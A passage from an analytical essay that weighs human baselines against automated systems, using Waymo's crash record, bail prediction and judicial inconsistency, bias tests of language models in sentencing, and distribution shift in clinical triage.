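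### The independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Waymo's researchers add unreported crashes to the human count, but the IIHS researchers instead removed crashes that people wouldn't have reported from the robotaxi count. They read companies' reports of 736 crashes on public roads between July 2021 and December 2024, and kept the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including borderline cases. Driverless Waymos had 64 of these in about 50 million miles.

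| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. Judging which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but counting the borderline ones makes Waymo's record look worse, not better. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own estimate.

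The 35% reduction in San Francisco seems inconsistent with Waymo's claim of 90% fewer injury crashes there. The figures differ partly because the 35% covers all police-reportable crashes, including those that only damaged property. For injury crashes, the IIHS data show a reduction of about 76%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the choice of human baseline. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, who had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Kusano and colleagues used only San Francisco County, where the police-reported rate was 3.98, or 5.82 after correcting for unreported crashes. Waymo's current baseline for the city, after reweighting, is 6.71. These sources cover slightly different years, but the choices appear to change the human rate about fivefold. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, about half the lowest of these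 figures, so it has an advantage under every baseline, though the size varies.

Austin was the only city where Waymo crashed more often than human drivers. IIHS's news release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives the difference as 4%, one percentage point higher than in the paper. That difference is based on two Waymo crashes in about 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.93. One crash fewer would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. Two crashes are compatible with a true average of 0.24 to 7.2 over that distance, so Waymo's real rate could have been as low as an eighth of the human rate or nearly four times as high.

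By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin. It reports about 11 injury crashes there, 84% fewer than the roughly 68 expected of human drivers. The IIHS figures for cyclists, like those for Austin, are based on very few crashes. They put Waymo's rate 19% above the human rate, but on only three crashes, and Waymo's later record shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists than expected of human drivers.

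### Deaths

Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries because human drivers rarely kill anyone. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths and says its cars haven't driven far enough for one.

A simple calculation shows how far is far enough. Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a fatal crash, and the true chance of one is $p$ per mile. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Values of $p$ that make this chance less than 5% are hard to believe, so the highest plausible value is the one that makes it exactly 5%:

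$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three: if no events occur in $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about $3/n$.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, and about 8.8 billion miles to measure its rate to within 20%.

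Teoh and colleagues collected data that give a human baseline closer to Waymo's driving. On surface streets in the four urban areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or once every 45 million miles. This rate is higher than the national figure partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver. By the rule of three, a fleet there would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it did better than human drivers.

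Waymo has driven twice that far, but not without a fatal crash. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a law firm's review of public records, counts three through August 2026:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A Tesla travelling at a reported 98 miles per hour hit several vehicles at a red light, according to DAM Firm's *Waymo Crash Data*. One was an empty, stationary Waymo. A 27-year-old man died.
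- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** An 18-year-old motorcyclist collided with a Waymo that was turning. Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025) says that a car then struck him and its driver fled.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into a Waymo's lane. The Waymo had already slowed to about 5 miles per hour, and he struck its left rear side. Police said that nobody was at fault, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

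Nobody has shown that a Waymo caused any of these deaths. The Tempe case is the least settled because, as Reyes points out, the charge against the driver who fled doesn't explain why the motorcycle hit the Waymo.

All three fatal crashes still belong in the comparison, since the human baseline also includes drivers who did nothing wrong. Two of them happened within the 271.3 million miles. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance, and the chance of two or fewer would have been about 6%. This is encouraging but just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo's cars probably do kill fewer people than human drivers, but for now that conclusion is extrapolated from injuries.

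### Is the average driver too low a bar?

The human baseline includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, so a sober, attentive driver could reasonably say that beating it is no great achievement. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unpleasant concept. Teoh and colleagues also say that a crash rate below the human one doesn't make a robotaxi "safe". Their baseline reflects how people drive on average, not how well a person could drive.

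Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the present level of harm, which includes harm caused by drunk drivers. This is a good answer when a robotaxi takes home someone who would otherwise have driven drunk. It's weaker when the robotaxi replaces a ride-hailing driver, who is probably sober, and weaker still when it replaces a bus. Streetsblog cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders.

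Nobody can yet compare Waymo's crash rate directly with that of sober drivers, because there are no reliable figures for how many miles people drive sober. But Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% of the average human rate, so careful drivers would match it only if they crashed less than a fifth as often as the average driver. Some probably do, but the objection to comparing Waymo with the average driver would be much stronger if Waymo were only 20% better than average.

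Both standards are useful. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should compare them with the traffic they would replace, because people also die while it waits for a better machine. An investigator asking whether a robotaxi did wrong in a particular crash should compare it with a careful driver, since "most people would have done worse" is no defence if most people drive badly. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, would also raise the standard as fleets grow. He said in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that robotaxis have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

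### Other companies and other roads

Waymo's record is evidence only about Waymo's cars, since its competitors use different sensors, software and rules about when to drive. Nobody can check whether those competitors do as well, because calculating a crash rate requires knowing the miles driven, and Waymo is the only major operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Teoh and colleagues identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company.

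Other companies disclose even less. Understanding AI reports that Tesla redacts the description of what happened from its federal crash reports. Apollo Go, a Chinese service, announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and a Berkeley researcher told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about crashes. The published records may also be better than is typical, since a company with a good record has more reason to publish it.

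The record doesn't automatically carry over to other roads either. In November 2025 Waymo began offering freeway trips in California. A year later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned its driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Sataua reports that three cars had driven into a closed construction zone and another had tried to get around police cars controlling traffic. Similar incidents had led to restrictions in May, and they continued despite Waymo's corrections. Waymo says the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a crash count would not reflect the hazard that led to the ban.

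Reimer also objects that Waymo keeps changing its software. Much of the 271.3 million miles was driven by versions no longer in use. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are fair. An average across many versions is good evidence that Waymo generally releases safe software, but weaker evidence that its latest version is safe.

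### From fewer crashes to fewer moral errors

In driving, unlike in the hospital software that ranked patients by cost, researchers count something close to what people care about. Still, most of Waymo's crashes don't seem to involve a wrong decision by the car. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and fault seemed mixed or unclear in only four. In an earlier batch of 45, the crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel fell off, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*.

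Waymo's advantage also appears to be larger in crashes where the driver is more likely to be at fault. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were themselves rear-ended only 40% less often. They judged that the Waymo was or may have been the main contributor in just 10 of its 64 crashes. Human drivers can't average such a low share in crashes with one another, because one of them is the main contributor in most of those crashes. So if moral errors are failures to take reasonable care, those that lead to crashes have probably fallen more steeply than crashes have. However, the evidence about fault comes mainly from Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes.

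Crash records leave out moral errors that don't lead to crashes. Waymos have made such errors in construction zones, and they have illegally passed school buses and blocked streets during a San Francisco power cut. Human drivers make them too, for example by speeding past a school without crashing. Nobody has counted these errors for both Waymos and human drivers. People would probably do worse on speeding, since Waymo's cars are programmed to keep to the limit, but it's much less clear who would do worse at making way for an ambulance.

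Even a well-documented crash can leave the moral question open. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, faster than a human could have, and the child had only minor injuries. But it was drop-off time, and NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, notes that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly. Understanding AI places the crash 40 feet outside a 15-mile-per-hour zone, while NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary federal account, places it within a school zone. Either way, it counts as one injury crash in Waymo's statistics.

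Philosophers have written a great deal about a different kind of case, in which a car must choose whom to kill. In Formosa and Ryan's example, the car counts heads before it swerves. None of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed seems to have involved such a choice. The closest was in Phoenix, where another vehicle hit a Waymo that had braked and changed lanes because of a dog. Such dilemmas may still occur once in many millions of miles, and a car's designers should decide what it will do in them, but they are too rare to much affect whether robotaxis make fewer moral errors than people.

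The moral decisions in the record are more ordinary. Designers have to decide how fast a car should pass a school, where it may stop, and what it should do after hitting someone. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have responded by making its cars less likely to move after a crash. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, climbed out of a moving Waymo. The car braked hard, rolled onto his foot, and stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off.

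## The human baseline in bail and sentencing

Judges' errors are harder to identify than drivers' errors. Almost everyone agrees that a crash is bad, so a driver who crashes more often than a machine is worse at something that matters. But if software recommends releasing a defendant and the judge jails him anyway, the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. Premise 2 is that humans err often, and from causes that machines lack. In the courts, much of the evidence for it consists of judges disagreeing with each other or with a machine, which supports the premise only if the judges' departures are errors.

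### Inconsistent judges

Judges disagree with one another. Some American immigration judges grant asylum in a high percentage of cases, while others almost never do. In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge published a study in which 50 federal judges read the same case files and proposed sentences. For one extortionist, the proposals ranged from 3 to 20 years in prison. Most of those judges were wrong if there was only one right sentence, but many of them may have been right if anything from 5 to 10 years would have been just. Even so, it is hard to defend a system in which a man's sentence depends so heavily on which judge he gets.

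*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* examines half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges and suggests measuring how well someone could predict each outcome before the judge hears the case. The more predictable the outcome, the less the hearing can have mattered. Some predictability is legitimate, since applicants from a country at war usually have stronger claims.

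Judges also respond to things the law tells them to ignore. Their oaths require them to set aside their feelings toward the people in front of them, as Rachlinski notes in *Heart Versus Head* (2015). A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes experiments in which judges failed to do so. They more often struck down a jail's policy of strip-searching new inmates when the challenger was a student protester than when he was a man accused of a violent crime, though they knew the ruling would cover every inmate. Although the legality of a search doesn't depend on what it turns up, they were also more willing to admit drug evidence when police had found heroin and a list of contacts at a high school than when police had found two marijuana cigarettes.

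The most famous finding of this kind is shakier. A 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings found that judges granted about 65% of requests right after a food break and almost none just before the next one. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, repeats these "hungry judges" figures as evidence of human bias. But Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the cases didn't come up in random order, because prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often, tended to come last before a break. The original researchers replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for this. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that part of the drop would appear if judges merely avoided starting long cases just before a break, since favourable rulings take longer. Hunger may still have a small effect, but the fall from 65% to almost nothing is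 too disputed to support premise 2.

### Predicting who will miss court

Bail is a better place to look for judges' errors because part of the judge's question is factual. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares New York City judges with software that predicts what defendants will do if released. New York law told judges to consider the risk that a defendant wouldn't come back to court, so "crime" in the study's main results means failure to appear, which is much less serious than robbery or assault.

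The researchers trained a model on past cases to predict the probability that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Its inputs included the current charge and the defendant's age and criminal record, but not race. The researchers then simulated a rule that released everyone below a cut-off probability and jailed everyone above it. When they set the cut-off so that the rule jailed as many people as the judges did, the crime rate would have fallen by up to 24.7%. When they set it to keep the crime rate level, the rule would have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people.

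The gains come from choosing different people to jail. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear in court. Judges also jailed many people whom the model rated much safer.

How far humans fall short of software also depends on which people researchers test and how. In an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 400 people from an online work platform read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. They were 62% accurate, and COMPAS was 65% accurate. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that when the experiment was repeated, software had a larger lead if participants weren't told after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely find out either.

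### The defendants whose outcomes nobody saw

Court records alone can't be used to check the New York simulation, because they don't show whether a jailed defendant would have skipped court if released. Whether a defendant skips court is a selective label, meaning that researchers see the outcome only when a particular decision was made, in this case release.

Suppose that 100 defendants look identical on paper, and that a judge releases 60 of them:

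| Group | Defendants | Fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 12 |
| Detained | 40 | Unknown |
| Detained, if they resemble the released | 40 | 8 |
| Detained, if the judge saw a real warning sign | 40 | 24 |

Software that learns from the 60 released defendants will give all 100 a 20% risk of failing to appear. That estimate is correct if the judge chose whom to detain more or less arbitrarily. But she may have noticed something that isn't in the file, such as a defendant who arrived with no family and gave a vague address. In that case, the 40 people she detained might fail to appear 60% of the time if the software released them, three times the predicted rate.

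Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. New York courts assign cases almost at random, so a lenient judge and a strict one in the same court see similar defendants. Suppose each gets 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 144 do. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 and have the software choose the 100 riskiest to jail. Because all 900 were actually released, the researchers know who failed to appear and don't have to guess. If 60 of those 100 failed to appear, then 120 of the remaining 800 did, compared with 144 of the 800 the strict judge released. The software would then have jailed as many people as the strict judge, with 24 fewer failures to appear.

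This comparison works only if the two judges get similar cases. Strict judges might sit more often at night, when police bring in different people, so the researchers compare judges who sat in the same place at similar times. The method also leaves the lenient judge's 100 detentions in place. It can show that software is better than a strict judge at choosing additional people to jail, but not what would happen if software released the people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

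The headline figures come from the simulation in which software ranks everyone. It has no outcomes for defendants whom judges jailed, so it assumes they would have failed as often as released defendants with similar records. In the example, it assumes 8 failures among the 40 detained defendants, when the true number might be 24. The comparison of lenient and strict judges doesn't need this assumption and also finds a gain, which makes the assumption more believable. But 41.9% is best read as an estimate of what good ranking could achieve if software decided alone. Judges who only see a risk score may ignore it.

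### Wrong predictions and different aims

Judges may also care about things other than court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues tried to account for this and found that their rule could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. That addresses the most obvious alternative aims, but not aims that the data don't record. A judge may release a woman who is quite likely to miss court because nobody else can look after her children. If she does miss court, her release will look like a bad prediction in the data, even though the judge may have judged the risk accurately and decided that the children mattered more.

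Later work by the economist Ashesh Rambachan tries to separate judges' mistakes from their aims. A strict judge and a lenient one can both be consistent. But suppose a judge jails people with a 10% risk and releases people with a 40% risk, and the two groups are alike in everything she could reasonably care about for its own sake. No degree of strictness explains this, so she must have misjudged the risk. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make such systematic mistakes. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, consider predicting risk intrinsically hard, even for experienced judges, because people handle probabilities badly.

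This is the best support for premise 2 from the courts, because it doesn't treat every departure from the software as an error. The figure is a minimum. The other judges may be predicting well, or they may be making mistakes that look the same in the data as unusual aims.

A change of aims can make good predictions irrelevant, as later happened in New York. A law that took effect there in January 2020 let people arrested for nonviolent crimes go home without bail, whatever their risk. Under such a law, jailing a shoplifter before trial is an error even if he would certainly have missed court. Yale Scientific cites an estimate that the law could reduce the number of people in jail before trial by 43%.

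### Why sentencing is harder than bail

No later event shows that a sentence was right. If a burglar serves three years and never steals again, three years may have been correct, one may have been enough, or he might have stopped anyway. Even perfect prediction of reoffending wouldn't settle which sentence was right, because preventing the offender's next crime is only one purpose of a sentence. Judges also try to give offenders what they deserve, deter other people, and sometimes show mercy.

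These purposes can conflict. German courts have convicted people in their nineties who worked in Nazi concentration camps. There is almost no chance that such a defendant will reoffend, so a court that sentenced by risk alone would impose no punishment. A 19-year-old who steals phones may be very likely to steal another, but few people think he deserves ten years in prison. Deterrence is even harder to observe, because it works on people who never come before the court, and the offender's later record contains no information about them.

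Developers could train software to match the sentences that judges have given in the past. This would treat those sentences as correct, even though judges are unreliable according to premise 2. Such software could at best reproduce the average judge's sentences with less variation. That would help defendants who would otherwise have faced a harsh judge and hurt those who would have faced a lenient one. It would also preserve any prejudice in the average.

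Another approach is to have software establish the facts and then derive the judgment from them. *Judging facts, judging norms* compared people who recorded only factual features, such as whether a dog in a photograph looked aggressive, with people who decided directly whether the dog broke a building's rules on pets. The factual records implied more violations than people found when they knew they were judging. People seem to make allowances when they apply a rule, and software that learns only from the facts won't learn to make them.

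### Two tests against the law

Researchers can also score judges by what rules and precedents require. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) describes an experiment in which 32 American federal judges each spent 55 minutes on a lightly altered appeal from a real war-crimes case. The researchers varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with a weak precedent and whether the file made the defendant likeable. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants.

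Posner and Saran (2025, *Judge AI*) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 of the judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, which was the opposite of the judges' behavior but matched that of law students in the experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, and none worked.

In the second test, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed a claim for damages from a car accident. They varied whether the court used an older rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened, or a more modern standard, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute and leaves more to the judge. They also varied where the accident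 happened and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no effect of sympathy.

In a follow-up called *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5. It followed the law every time, while the 61 judges did so 52% of the time. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the judges had sometimes made factual mistakes as well as legal ones, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

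One experiment was about whether to uphold a lower court's decision, and the other was about which state's law applied to a car accident. Neither was about sentencing, and both questions have something closer to a textbook answer than the question of how many years someone should serve.

A judge who awarded full compensation every time would have scored about 50% if the correct law capped damages in half of the versions, so the judges' score of 52% doesn't show that they chose between the two states' laws at random. Klerman and Spamann report in an earlier version of the paper that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to follow the older rule. So at least some of the departures from the law came from settled habits or preferences, which could be good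 or bad.

### Error or discretion

On one reading, the judges were wrong because a legislature or a higher court had already settled the question, and they either misunderstood the answer or let their feelings override it. Such errors are unfair to people. If a likeable war criminal wins an appeal that an unlikeable one would lose on the same law, the unlikeable one has a legitimate complaint.

On the other reading, the judges were doing their job, because people who write rules can't foresee every case and someone has to notice when following a rule would produce a bad result. Norton (2025), a bankruptcy judge, quotes Posner and Saran's own view that the apparent weakness of human judges "is actually a strength" for this reason. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, but concedes that judges applying a standard may be using discretion the law gives them.

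Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, explain why the law needs such judgment. If a sign reads "no vehicles in the park", dictionaries or a language model can help predict whether most people would call an ambulance a vehicle. But whether to fine an ambulance driver who comes to collect someone having a heart attack depends on the rule's purpose, which even a perfect prediction of ordinary usage wouldn't settle. Their argument is about interpreting legal words, but it applies even more strongly to sentencing, where the law often sets a range and leaves the choice within it to the judge.

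Posner and Saran also argue, unconvincingly, that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students. Professionals are probably better judges than students overall, but they could still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm, and the dispute is about whether judges should ignore it.

If the judges were using discretion, they should depart from the law more often under a standard that allows it than under a fixed rule that forbids it. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence of that difference, which counts against discretion as the whole explanation.

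Judges who use discretion should be able to give their reasons. In the war-crimes experiment, the judges' written opinions discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character, although it appears to have influenced them strongly. Either they didn't know what was influencing them or they didn't want to say. Posner suggests that this gap is normal, because judges justify decisions in formal legal terms that don't fully describe how they reach them. Even if that is true, a defendant can't appeal against a reason he never sees. The same objection applies to language models, since Posner doubts that the reasons they give are the ones behind their decisions.

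Researchers could also show each judge both versions of a case and ask whether the difference between them justifies a different result. A judge who says yes and can explain why to the losing side is exercising discretion, while one who is embarrassed has probably found an error. The experiments couldn't do this because each judge saw only one version.

On the present evidence, the war-crimes judges seem more likely to have been swayed by sympathy than to have chosen to be merciful. But there were only about 16 judges for each defendant, and the larger experiment found no effect of sympathy. The motives of the judges in the car-accident case are less clear. A judge could openly cite the aim of compensating an injured passenger in full, and calling all of the 48% moral errors would assume that the law was right every time. So premise 2 holds for some bail decisions, but nobody knows how much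 of the judges' departure from GPT-5 falls under it.

### Biases in language models

A sympathetic defendant did not sway GPT-4o's decisions, which fits the idea that machines lack the human causes of error. But broader tests have found that many other factors that should be irrelevant do affect language models' responses.

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on Chinese criminal cases. They took 1,100 real court documents, changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the trial was broadcast online, and asked the models for a sentence. They varied 65 kinds of detail, producing 177,100 versions. They removed cases in which a detail could legally matter, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They found inconsistency and bias across the models, with stronger biases for demographic details than for others. Newer and larger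 models were not significantly fairer.

The study found that more accurate models were also more biased, where accuracy means closeness to the sentences that Chinese judges actually gave. Improving accuracy may therefore not fix bias. A likely explanation is that a model that imitates judges well also picks up their prejudices, in which case it does have the human causes of error, acquired from the judges. The study doesn't show that the models are more biased than the judges, because no judge sentenced the altered versions of the cases.

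Liu did compare models with people, using five models from 2025 and short invented cases. Each case came in versions that differed in one detail. In one, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. Being a victim doesn't make her a better person, but people rate her character slightly higher when the iPad breaks, and so did the models:

| Irrelevant detail | What changes | Effect on people | Effect on models |
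|---|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks the student's iPad | Rating of her character, out of 9 | +0.5 | +0.5 to +1.9 |
| A company accused of discrimination is prestigious | Damages | 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3.1 times as high |
| An embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence | +8 months | −3 to +13 months |
| An expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence, out of 10 | +1.5 | +0.1 to +0.6 |

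The effect of being a victim was larger in four of the five models than in people, and averaged about twice the human effect. For the embezzler, DeepSeek V3.1 showed a larger bias than people did, while the other models that answered showed little. The models were better than people at ignoring the expert's university. Liu also reports that, unlike people, the models didn't mark down a sexual assault victim who had at first consented. But the two models that allow a direct comparison gave both victims the maximum score of 9, so neither model could have rated her higher than the other victim.

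These tests are small, with about ten valid answers per version, and the human figures mostly come from psychology experiments and mock jurors. A model could be more biased than a mock juror but less biased than a judge, or the reverse. The variation in the answers is more worrying for a court. Ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10, and Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded damages ranging from $20 million to $325 million.

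This seems to contradict GPT-5's perfect consistency in the car-accident case. The likely reason is that a choice between two states' laws leaves much less room for variation than a sum of money does. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) found the same kind of fragility in published experiments that used language models to interpret contracts and statutes, where small changes to the prompt could reverse the answer. A defendant has no more reason to accept a sentence that depends on the wording of a prompt than one that depends on which judge hears the case.

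One practical advantage of software is that researchers can test a model on thousands of altered cases before it is used in a real one, and its developers can then try to correct the problems they find. No court could ask a judge to sentence the same man 161 times with a different detail each time, so much of the bias in human sentencing will stay harder to measure than bias in software.

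## Distribution shift in clinical triage

Testing software on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it helps only if the real cases resemble the test cases. Premise 4 is that they do. Hospital triage is a hard test of that premise, because an emergency department has to take whoever comes in, and its patients change with the season, the hour and the neighbourhood.

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines distribution shift in triage, the gap between tested cases and real ones. Let $x$ be the information the system gets about a patient and $y$ the correct urgency level. Developers work with cases from a source distribution $P_S(x,y)$, and the system is then used on cases from a target distribution $P_T(x,y)$. Tests before launch measure errors under $P_S$, but the errors that matter to patients are those under $P_T$.

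The distribution $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ can shift through either factor. The mix of cases, $P(x)$, changes when a hospital that tested its software on adults starts using it for children. The link between signs and outcomes, $P(y \mid x)$, can change too. A fever and a dry cough called for a different response in April 2020 than they had six months earlier. The same patient with the same illness can also be described differently, as when $x$ is a message from a frightened relative instead of a nurse's note. All of these changes can happen without anyone altering a case on purpose.

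### How a changed mix can reverse the result

Suppose an AI system rates 2% of routine cases and 40% of unusual cases wrongly, while clinicians rate 6% of routine cases and 20% of unusual cases wrongly. If a share $u$ of patients are unusual, the overall error rates are

$$\text{AI: } 0.02(1-u) + 0.40u = 0.02 + 0.38u$$

$$\text{Clinicians: } 0.06(1-u) + 0.20u = 0.06 + 0.14u$$

The two are equal when $0.24u = 0.04$, so when one patient in six is unusual.

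| Share of unusual cases | AI error rate | Clinicians' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| About 17% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 11.5% | 9.5% |

A hospital where 5% of patients are unusual could correctly report that AI makes 42% fewer errors than its clinicians. If a hospital where 25% are unusual replaced its clinicians with the AI because of that report, it would get 21% more errors. The AI and the clinicians each have the same error rate on a given kind of case at both hospitals, so the result reverses only because the second hospital has a larger share of unusual patients.

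The example assumes that AI is weaker than clinicians on unusual cases, which has to be shown for real systems. Clinicians also do worse on unusual cases than on routine ones. Premise 4 can also be false in a way that favours AI, since a test full of unusual cases would understate how well this system does in a hospital with few of them.

Introducing a system can change which patients come to the hospital. If a chatbot persuades people with colds to stay at home, a larger share of the remaining patients will be unusual cases, and any software used there will have to handle a harder mix of cases than the one it was validated on.

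### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of this kind predates the use of language models in hospitals. Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, supplied a model that warned staff when a patient seemed to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it 76–83% of the time.

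In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model gave a stay with sepsis a higher risk score than a stay without it 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's probably came from different definitions of sepsis rather than from the change in patients.

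In April 2020 the Michigan hospital switched the model off because it was raising too many false alarms. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) explains that the arrival of covid patients had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is a clearer case of a changed link. The hospital's doctors knew there was a pandemic, but the model had no input that indicated one.

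### Better diagnoses from emergency records

Language models have since produced much stronger results. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced physicians on 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and the physicians read the same records from three points in each patient's visit and listed the likeliest diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess, they nearly always answered that they couldn't tell. The table gives the share of patients for whom each list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

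| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, when the records contain the least information, o1 was right about 51 patients, while the two physicians were right about 42 and 38. By the time of admission, o1 was right about only two more patients than the better physician. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and current models would probably do better.

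This is a real gain in diagnosis, but triage is a decision about who is seen first. A nurse can see that a patient needs immediate help without knowing what is wrong. Even a correct diagnosis may not show how urgent a case is, since asthma can be a nuisance or kill someone within the hour. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency departments are often more concerned with triage and immediate treatment than with diagnostic accuracy, and they call the experiment a proof of concept.

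The choice of patients also limits how far the result applies to triage. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, explains that the sample came from patients admitted to a general ward or intensive care. This excluded everyone the emergency department sent home, both healthy people and any whose heart attacks had been missed. Much of the purpose of triage is to separate patients who need a bed from those who can safely go home. The triage records also included the nurse's urgency rating, so o1 started from a human triage decision. The human baseline was the two physicians, who were specialists in internal medicine, rather than the nurses who do triage.

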